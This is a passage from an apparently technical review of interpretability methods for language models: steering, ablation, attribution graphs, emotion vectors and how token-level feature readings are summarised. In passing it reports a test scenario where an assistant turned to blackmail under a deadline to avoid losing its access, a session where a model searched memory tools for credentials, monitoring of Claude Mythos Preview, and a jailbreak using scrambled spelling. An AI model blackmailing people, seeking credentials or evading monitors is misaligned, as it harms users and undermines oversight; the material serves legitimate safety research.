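These strengths are large. The average length of the residual stream in Qwen was about 1,577 on the prompts, so a push of 500 is almost a third of that length, while Sofroniew and colleagues raised Claude's blackmail rate with a push of a twentieth of the residual stream's length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set their scale by the length of the residual stream, not by the feature's own activations. Their experiment therefore shows that the direction can produce the contemplative voice, but not whether the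 feature ever has that effect in an ordinary conversation.

We also don't know how common such features are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 features in Qwen that best distinguished its typical introspective replies and found no other convincing case. They don't conclude that the switch is rare, because the text was usually already repetitive when steering was strong enough to change Qwen's style. They had also labelled the features from the model's replies to their own prompts. A label based on a broader collection of texts might have covered both voices.

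### Broken text that passes the usual checks

A change in behaviour under steering is weak evidence about a feature if the model has stopped writing sensibly. Researchers often check for this with simple rules that flag a reply if it is nearly empty, repeats one word several times in a row, or contains a long run of the same character. These rules don't catch replies that repeat whole phrases.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words in a reply divided by the total number of words, and compared it with that of unsteered replies to the same prompts. For the disclaimer feature at +500, the simple rules flagged none of the 96 replies. But lexical diversity had dropped to 46% of its unsteered level, and only 12 replies had varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 without steering.

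Another common check uses the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. This can wrongly favour replies that repeat a phrase over replies that really change style, because repetition is easier to predict.

These problems can make a breakdown in the model's output look like a finding. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with three features at once, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. At a strength of +500, philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 replies to requests for a soup recipe, an explanation of car engines or instructions for changing a tyre. But every reply was repetitive and lexical diversity was 35% of normal, so the philosophical words don't show that the features controlled the subject of the text.

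The result was much cleaner in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding a feature for descriptions of AI capabilities put related vocabulary into 50–80% of replies to the same kinds of request, with normal diversity and little repetition. Steering can therefore change what a text is about while keeping it coherent, and checking diversity helps to show when this has happened.

### Features together, and random directions as controls

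When the same three Qwen features were subtracted together at −500, one recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and continued with headings followed by meaningless codes. Subtracting any one of the features alone at −500 left the recipes intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can work without one of the three, but needs some of them to fill a text with concrete content.

Part of the difference is simply that three vectors make a bigger push than one. The features' pairwise cosine similarities are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so three vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length

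$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At −500, the joint push therefore has a length of about 955, so the fair comparison is with a single direction at −1000. The table shows how many replies contained the codes.

| What they subtracted | Replies with codes |
|---|---|
| The three features, at −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
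| 50 random directions, one at a time, at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, at −500 each | 0 of 360 |

The joint set, the single feature and the random directions all changed the residual stream by nearly the same amount, so the size of the change can't explain the difference in their effects. Even on the recipe prompt alone, codes appeared in 4 of 12 replies steered with the joint set, compared with 2 of 400 steered with random directions.

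The evidence that the features matter *only* together is weaker. The confidence intervals for the joint push and the single feature overlap slightly. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted features from Llama at matched size, subtracting them together broke 5 of 24 replies and subtracting a single feature broke 3 of 24, which is not a clear difference. Random directions of matched size broke none of 120 replies.

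The model may also not need these features to write recipes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose them because they were more active on introspective replies than on recipes and instructions. If a feature is inactive on a recipe, subtracting 500 pushes the activations in a direction the feature never would. The damage shows that the model is sensitive to that push, but not that it uses the features when it writes recipes.

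Steering with random directions is a useful control, but it also affects the model's output. In Qwen, it lowered lexical diversity to 65% of normal, as the philosophy feature did, and often changed the content of the reply. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note that *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025), a paper on how steering undermines models' safety, had already shown that random directions have effects of their own.

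When researchers use random directions as a control, it helps to compare the kind of change as well as its size. Steering with the joint features and steering with random directions both damaged Qwen's output, but only the joint features regularly filled recipes with codes.

### Removing the same feature in different texts

Ablation avoids steering too strongly, because it takes a feature from its natural value to zero. But removing the same feature may have different effects in different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much these effects vary in Gemma 2 2B, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

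Let $z$ be the list of SAE activations at a token and $D$ the decoder that turns it back into a residual stream vector. The method compares the full reconstruction with one that lacks feature $j$:

$$\bar h = D(z) \qquad \hat h_j = D(z - z_j e_j) \qquad \Delta_j = \phi(\hat h_j) - \phi(\bar h)$$

The vector $e_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for every other feature, so subtracting $z_j e_j$ sets only that feature's activation to zero. The function $\phi$ is the rest of the model, which turns the feature activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. $\Delta_j$ lists how much each token's score changes when feature $j$ is set to zero.

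Hoang and colleagues compare with the reconstruction $\bar h$ because a comparison with the original vector $h$ would mix in the SAE's own error:

$$\hat h_j - h = (\hat h_j - \bar h) + (\bar h - h)$$

Suppose the SAE reconstructs $h = (3, 1, 0)$ as $(2.8, 1.1, 0.1)$, and the feature contributes $(1.6, 1.2, 0)$ to that reconstruction. Removing the feature leaves $(1.2, -0.1, 0.1)$. This differs from the original $h$ by $(-1.8, -1.1, 0.1)$, which includes the SAE's reconstruction error, so if we compared it with the original run, some of the change in the output would come from that error. Comparing it with the full reconstruction isolates the feature's contribution, but then both runs use a reconstruction, and neither is quite the run that the reading was about.

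Removing a feature always changes the residual stream along the same line, $-z_j d_j$. Later layers then combine this change with everything else in the text, so $\Delta_j$ can point in a different direction each time. To measure the agreement, Hoang and colleagues scaled each of the $n$ effects to length 1, giving vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the similarity of every pair:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

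$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same proportions, and near 0 if the effects have nothing in common. Features whose effects had no single consistent direction were tested further for simpler patterns, such as effects that all lie within a few directions.

They expected the answer to depend on what a feature does. A value-like feature is tied to a piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whichever word followed an earlier phrase. They looked for value-like features by searching for the set that would let them change the country a model gives for a city without changing the city's language or continent. They chose as pointer-like the features active on at least 90% of examples of copying, labelling, rule-following and translation tasks.

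They repeated the search on ReLU and TopK SAEs, described earlier, and on Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones. The table leaves out features with too few measurable effects.

| Features | Number analysed | One consistent direction | A few directions or similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14.0%) |
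| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |

The result for pointer-like features makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A researcher who expected it to promote a fixed set of words would find no consistent effect, even if the model used the feature every time.

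More surprisingly, few value-like features have a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another. But their value-like sets probably also include other kinds of features. The ReLU set originally had 12,900 features, about a fifth of that SAE, and they are unlikely to all represent countries. Scaling every effect to the same length also gives negligible effects as much weight as large ones, and the direction of a negligible effect may be mostly noise.

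The experiments show that ablating a feature in one sentence is a poor guide to what it does in another. But the percentages also depend on the cut-offs, and the experiments cover only one layer of one small model, so I would not conclude that fewer than 2% of features in general have a consistent effect.

### Features that detect a concept well but steer badly

A failed steering test can also mislead, because a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be bad for producing it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two abilities for 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

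To test detection, they had a language model write texts with and without each concept, including misleading ones that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to bring the concept into its replies. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

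$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

A reply that gets a zero on any rating scores zero overall. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, used half of the instructions to choose the best one, and reported its score on the other half.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
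| Contrast vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A researcher who used steering to decide which readings to trust would have rejected the probe's readings despite their accuracy.

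An average steering score of 0.165 means that at most about one reply in six got at least 1 on all three ratings, because any reply that did has a harmonic mean of at least 1. But making a model mention a concept in an unrelated reply is hard, and it isn't the same as showing that the model uses the feature when the concept is present. Wu and colleagues also blame the labels for part of the SAEs' poor performance, because automatic labelling tends to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

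Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that the problem lies in the choice of features. They give each feature two scores based on the words that the logit lens lists for it. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered well, but those with high input scores steered poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering by a factor of two to three, which matched methods that learn from labelled examples.

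Other work has found the same mismatch. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested whether the SAEs with more understandable features were also better at steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with more understandable features also steered better.

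Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. Steering scores were 53% higher than with Arad and colleagues' selection method, and the correlation with clarity disappeared. The improvement may be partly inflated, because they evaluated several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best.

Researchers still disagree about whether SAEs are good for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. For feature readings, though, the ranking matters less than how Arad and colleagues improved the results, which was by keeping only features with strong effects on the output. A successful steering test is then evidence about those features, but it doesn't validate a different feature with the same label that detects the concept better, and a monitor would probably use the better detector.

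### Steering at every token

A reading concerns a particular token, but most steering isn't limited to one token. Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview by adding vectors at every token position, sometimes in several layers at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered at every token, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and each new token as the model wrote it.

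Suppose $Y$ is the score of some output, such as a plea for help, and $g_t$ is how much $Y$ rises when the feature's activation at token $t$ rises by 1. For small changes, steering everywhere with strength $c$ raises $Y$ by about

$$c \sum_t g_t$$

while the feature's natural activation $a_t$ at one token contributes about $a_t g_t$. The table uses the activations from the earlier desperation example, with invented values for $g_t$.

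| Token | Natural activation $a_t$ | Effect per unit $g_t$ | Natural contribution $a_t g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| lost | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| everything | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| so | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Steering every token with strength 1 raises the score by 1.2. Three quarters of the increase comes from "We" and "so", where the feature was not active in the ordinary run. At "everything", where a heatmap would be darkest, the feature contributes nothing. The steering result would correctly show what desperation can do to this model, but it would not show what the feature does at "everything".

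In a long session the difference is much greater, because the feature may normally be active at a few dozen tokens out of thousands, while steering raises it at all of them. Once steering changes one word of the reply, the model generates the later words from the altered text while still being steered, so small differences can build up.

Steering everywhere may also explain the refusals in the credentials session. Without steering, the feature was active on and off and peaked at the tools for reading memory. Steering raised it throughout, including at the user's harmless request to fix a bug. If the model then represented the whole task as unsafe, refusing it would be reasonable. We can't tell from this whether the model would also have refused if steering had raised the feature only at the memory tools.

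Some experiments steer more locally. In the preference study, Sofroniew and colleagues steered only at the tokens that named an activity, which brought the intervention closer to the readings they wanted to explain.

### Changing one feature at one token by a natural amount

To test whether a feature mattered at a particular token, researchers would have to change it there, by an amount that occurs in ordinary text. In the credentials session, they could stop at the token where "unsafe and risky code" was most active, just before the model used the memory tools. They could lower the feature to its value when the model proposes a harmless debugging tool, leave the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, and let the model continue. If the feature helped cause the search, the model should carry it out less often. Raising the feature slightly at the same token would show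 whether a small increase makes the search more likely or already triggers a refusal.

Besides the usual steering controls, such as random directions of the same length, the test needs two more. The first changes, by the same amount, other features that are about as active at that token. The second changes the original feature at a different token where it is equally active, which would show whether the effect depends on where the feature is changed.

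Small changes will often have small effects, so the test also needs many runs. If the model goes ahead in 50% of ordinary continuations and 40% of altered ones, researchers need about 385 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate drops only to 45%, they need about 1,560 of each. Where the outcome is a single next token, they can compare its probability directly instead of sampling many runs.

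Hoang and colleagues came close to this test in part of their study on pointer-like features. They set the selected features to zero only at the last token of the prompt, and kept the reconstruction error. For comparison, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly. On examples that the model had answered correctly, removing nine selected TopK features lowered its accuracy at the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the comparison sets left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the comparison sets in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE (95.7% against 98.3%).

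This is good evidence that the model uses those features at that token, even though features of this kind almost never had consistent effects across texts. However, the tasks had one-token answers, and the features were tested in groups of 4 to 78. A flagged moment in a long session usually involves a claim about one feature, and the outcome is a series of actions that may begin many tokens later.

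## Whether an effect can be credited to one token and one feature

Each token may have a few hundred active features, so a session of a thousand tokens can have a few hundred thousand feature activations at a single layer. Researchers can't remove them one at a time and rerun the model, so they usually estimate each activation's effect with gradients and intervene only on the few features that look important.

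### Estimating an effect from the gradient

Let $Y$ be the score the model gives to some output. The gradient of $Y$ at token $t$, written $\nabla_{h_t} Y$, lists how fast the score rises as each coordinate of the residual stream there increases. Gradient attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the dot product of its direction and this gradient:

$$\text{attribution}_t = f(h_t)\,\bigl(d \cdot \nabla_{h_t} Y\bigr)$$

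The feature from the earlier example is active at 2.0 with direction $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. If the gradient is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, the dot product is 0.4 and the attribution is $2.0 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. Removing the feature at this token would therefore lower the score by an estimated 0.8. The estimate is exact if the score depends linearly on the residual stream.

If the gradient were $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, as in the earlier example of a later layer that misses the feature, the attribution would be $2.0 \times (0.48 - 0.48) = 0$. The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the model gives the gradients at every token.

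### When either of two features is enough

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of removing a feature altogether. Recall the model that adds a safety warning when either a fire feature or a poison feature is active. Let the strength of the warning be

$$m = \min(1, f_1 + f_2)$$

with both features active at 1. Their sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either has no effect. Both gradients are zero, and so are both attributions. Removing one feature leaves $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so ablating them one at a time also suggests that neither matters. But removing both takes $m$ from 1 to 0.

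Integrated gradients are a partial remedy. Instead of using the gradient only at the features' actual values, this method averages it while raising all the features together from zero:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = f_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}(\alpha f_1, \alpha f_2)\, d\alpha$$

The sum is below the cap until $\alpha$ reaches one half, so each gradient is 1 up to that point and 0 afterward. Each feature gets a credit of 0.5, and the credits add up to the full effect of 1.

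But the credits don't show how the features work together. The table compares the warning with two other rules, again with both features active at 1.

| Rule | Gradient attribution, each | Integrated gradients, each | Drop if one is removed | Drop if both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, f_1+f_2)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed: $\max(0, f_1+f_2-1)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
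| They add up: $f_1+f_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated gradients give two features the same credits when either is enough to produce the effect as when both are needed, although removing one feature eliminates the effect only in the second case. The credits also depend on the path. If we raised $f_1$ to its full value before raising $f_2$, $f_1$ would get all the credit for the warning. The model may also never produce the half-strength activations along the path.

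Researchers can distinguish the three rules by joint ablation, which means removing the features together as well as separately. The drop from removing both features is larger than the sum of the separate drops if either feature is enough, smaller if both are needed, and equal if their effects add up. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a steering version of this test when they subtracted three Qwen features separately and together.

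Researchers need some way of choosing which groups of features to test, because there are so many combinations. With 300 active features at one token, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Across a thousand such tokens, there are about 45 billion pairs, including pairs of features at different tokens.

### Tracing a path from the prompt to the output

An attribution graph can suggest such groups. It breaks an effect into steps, from the tokens in the prompt through intermediate features to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's main account of the method, applies it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

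They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which has sparse features like an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLPs with these features and added fixed error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also froze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

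Each feature in the graph is tied to a token position, so the same feature at two tokens appears as two nodes. The strength of the connection from node $s$ to a later node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the first node's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of the second node's input with respect to it, with the frozen parts held constant. This is gradient attribution with another feature as the target. Because everything between the two nodes is now linear, the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input, before its activation threshold applies.

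In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote that word's first letter in the right place, and from there to the output. Three features were active on "Digital", responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Because all three fed the same later features, Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one group. Here, it makes sense to credit an effect to one token, but not to only one of its features.

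Other effects come from several tokens at once, so they can't be credited to any one of them. When the same model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path starts from the words about playing a sport and another from the name. Ablating either group of features greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, which suggests that the two paths work in parallel.

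Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some features track the rough size of the sum, while others compute its last digit. Suppressing features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same because the rough-size path still supplied it.

But these interventions were often stronger than removal. In many of them, Ameisen and colleagues set a group of features to the negative of their normal values, and generally chose the range of layers where this had the largest effect. The results are good evidence that the paths exist, but they can exaggerate how much each path contributes in an ordinary run.

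Outside researchers can at least use the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for this and cautioned that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds similar graphs but limits them to the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the library to trace the features behind linear probes, so researchers can study where a reading came from as well as what it leads to.

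### Why the model looked at a token

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token it came from, which is sometimes the main thing we want to know. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but doesn't show the probable reason, which is that an attention head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" last time.

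The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly chose option (B), 1945, as the end of the Second World War, the graph credited features at the "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model had singled out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that the model's choice depended on them.

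Attention can be credited to features, but the credit goes to pairs. If we write the residual streams at positions $s$ and $t$ as sums of features and leave out errors, constants and scaling, the score for how well the query at $s$ matches the key at $t$ is

$$(W_Q h_s) \cdot (W_K h_t) = \sum_{i,j} f_i(h_s)\, f_j(h_t)\,(W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j)$$

Each term in an attention score depends on one feature at each of the two positions. With a hundred active features at each position, each head's score for that pair has 10,000 terms. Raising one score reduces the attention left for other tokens, because the attention weights add up to 1.

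*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns as interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features in the queries and keys, including features that bind related items. It attributes the attention scores to these features and reports how much of each score remains unexplained. Both approaches reduce the gap in the original graphs, but they make it even harder to credit an effect to a single token, because attention always involves at least two tokens.

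### How much the graphs leave unexplained

The error terms make a graph's output match the model's, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases, in which the model was at least 80% confident, and cases that the model got wrong.

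One example graph had a reported replacement score of 0.61, meaning that about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to tokens in the prompt and 39% came from error terms. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for explaining a feature's immediate inputs, was 0.80. The influence calculation uses the absolute strength of each connection, so the 61% is a share of the total strength of all paths, including any paths whose effects cancel each other out.

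The errors can also fall on the tokens a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues examined a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training, in which a request for password-stealing software had scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

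By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which it suppresses when it recognises a name. This can bring back the problem with $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$. We can write the same rule as

$$m = 1 - g, \qquad g = \max(0,\, 1 - f_1 - f_2)$$

Here, $m$ could be the tendency to answer, $g$ the "can't answer" feature, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ two features that recognise the person. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have activation 1, $g$ is zero, so a graph of active features has no path from either of them to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and including features that were active for at least one of the questions.

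Graphs are still useful for deciding what to test. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but became less accurate over many layers. Each graph also covers only one output token, so one graph can't explain a whole series of actions.

### Readings that follow the present moment

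The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues track the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood, and that emotion can belong to anyone in the text. Strong activation at a token therefore does not necessarily reflect the assistant's own state.

The blackmail scenario shows how misleading this can be. The "desperate" vector rose sharply at an email expressing the executive's desperation ("I'm begging you to keep this private"), before the assistant had planned anything. It was active again later, when the assistant worked out that it had seven minutes left before its access was restricted. Both passages would be dark on a heatmap, but only the later one is about the assistant's own situation.

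Context still affects these local readings. In another test, users said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The readings for "happy" differed mainly at "hard" and "good" in early layers, but in late layers they still differed throughout the description of the party, and the difference was large at the colon after "Assistant". The words about the party cannot by themselves explain why the readings there differed.

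Emotion readings at that colon help predict those in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who is sure their chest pains are nothing to worry about. They sampled the first 20 tokens of each reply. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation that ended the user's message. Eight messages are a small sample, and the colon is right next to the reply, but the higher correlation suggests that by the colon, the model has begun to represent the tone of its answer.

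The direction to look at for a character's emotion also depends on whether that character is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, and made separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. Each kind of vector was similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, but the two kinds were nearly perpendicular to each other. They found the same pattern when they replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

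The vectors made from stories resemble those for the current speaker. If a story-based "desperate" vector is inactive during the user's turn, the model may still represent the assistant as desperate at those tokens along a different direction. To check, a researcher would need vectors for both the current speaker and the other speaker.

### How attention can recover a state that no token holds

A model can keep track of a character's emotions without a lasting reading of them. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts that described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. At a word such as "her", activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers but rose in later ones, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when it is relevant, so the vector doesn't have to be active in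 between.

Attention can even produce a state that was not present at any earlier token. Suppose one token holds the fact that a deadline is close, represented as $(1, 0)$, and another holds the fact that the work is unfinished, represented as $(0, 1)$. At the current token, an attention head gives half its weight to each, and its output matrix doubles the result:

$$2 \times \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, 1)\right] = (1, 1)$$

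A later MLP computes desperation as $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, which is 1 at the current token but 0 for either fact alone. A heatmap for desperation would be blank at both earlier tokens, although the model had all the information needed to compute it.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a lasting emotional state, if there is one, might be stored implicitly in the keys and values that attention reads. They also consider that it might be represented nonlinearly. They found no direction for a lasting state, which is consistent with both ideas but doesn't show that such a state exists.

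This also makes it harder to credit an effect to one token. If we ablate the desperation feature at the current token, the model may compute it again at the next one from the same two facts. The output might then change only if we ablate the feature at both tokens. The warning example had the same problem, but with two features at one token.

### Features tied to the current word

Some SAE features may be local because they mainly detect the current word. *Tokenized SAEs*, a blog post about small models, reports that a residual stream vector deep into a text often resembles the vector the model would produce for the last token alone. Many SAE features therefore reconstruct particular tokens. In a public SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, about 76% of features responded to at least one short, common sequence of words.

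The post attributes this partly to the training data. An SAE sees common words and phrases vastly more often than any particular broader context, so it learns to reconstruct them well. The proposed remedy is a lookup table that adds a learned vector for the current token to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$\hat{h}_t = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + u_{\text{token}(t)} + \sum_i f_i(h_t)\, d_i$$

Because $u$ already accounts for the token, the features can represent other information. In a small comparison of 20 features, adding the table to a TopK SAE raised the features' average complexity score from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5. However, the context still matters even when the full vector resembles the last token's vector. According to the post, replacing the full vector with one based on the last few tokens makes the model worse at predicting text.

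Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how widely a feature draws on its context. For a feature active at the last token of a passage, they calculate how sensitive its activation $f$ is to the starting vector $x_t$ of each token, then turn these sensitivities into shares:

$$p_t = \frac{\lVert \partial f / \partial x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_{t'} \lVert \partial f / \partial x_{t'} \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

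The nonlocality $H$ is 0 if all the influence comes from one token and 3 if it comes equally from eight tokens. With the usual window of 128 tokens, the maximum is 7. Lin and colleagues average $H$ over the passages that activate the feature most.

In Gemma 2 2B, nonlocality rose with depth until about the middle layers. Features ranked in roughly the same order of nonlocality in encyclopedia articles, maths problems and Python code, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.92. When a feature known to depend on context was paired with one tied to particular tokens, the context feature had the higher nonlocality in 73–84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

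High nonlocality does not guarantee that a feature is abstract. The measure captures how many tokens influence a feature, not how far away they are or what they contribute. A feature that depended on a single opening bracket a hundred tokens earlier would score close to zero. Lin and colleagues found that features with higher nonlocality were less likely to respond when someone merely inserted a relevant word (a correlation of −0.46). But these features also tended to miss paraphrases more often (a correlation of 0.27), whereas we would expect abstract features to miss fewer.

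Lin and colleagues' most useful result is that most of the features that effectively help a model resist jailbreaks have low nonlocality and respond to position in the text. Other researchers had selected the features by comparing plain harmful requests with harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. Steering with them reduced successful jailbreaks, which showed that they affected the model's behaviour, but it would be wrong to infer that most of them recognised harmful intent.

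If ordinary SAEs favour local features, one can also train them differently. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside a fifth of an SAE's features for broad content and train them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. For passage $i$ in a batch, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the activations of these features at token $t$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The main part of the added loss is

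$$-\log \frac{\exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

The loss is low when adjacent tokens in the same passage have similar activations and tokens from different passages do not. Without the comparison between passages, the SAE could achieve a low loss by giving these features the same values on every token.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on a text spliced together from Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. Its most active features changed cleanly at the boundaries between passages, while those of a Matryoshka SAE fluctuated from token to token. The smoother features also matched the subject of each passage, so the model's activations contain broad information that ordinary SAEs tend to break up.

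A steady heatmap from an SAE trained to produce steady activations is weak evidence that the model itself maintains a lasting state. How local a concept looks depends partly on how researchers trained the features.

### Maximum, mean and single-token summaries

To compare whole texts, researchers have to reduce each text's token readings to one number. The earlier sentence "We lost everything, so" had SAE activations for desperation of 0, 0.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The table gives three summaries of it, along with two variations.

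| Text | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence as it stands | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The sentence followed by ten tokens at 0 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Five tokens at 0.8 each | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The maximum suited the monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview because ordinary text doesn't dilute it. But it is sensitive to stray peaks and may pick up a peak in text that someone other than the assistant wrote. In the blackmail scenario, the executive's email could trigger the monitor even if the assistant then behaved well.

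The mean is more stable and better suited to measuring general tone. But it is the same for the short burst in the original sentence as for steady activity at 0.8, and it shrinks as neutral text is added. When Sofroniew and colleagues searched more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts for interesting examples, they ranked the transcripts by the mean over the assistant's tokens only, which excluded emotions that the vectors had detected in the user's words.

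Reading a feature at one fixed token allows a fair comparison between texts, as long as the token plays the same role in each. The colon after "Assistant" works well for predicting the tone of a reply. The last token of our sentence is a poor choice because its reading is 0 even though the sentence is about losing everything.

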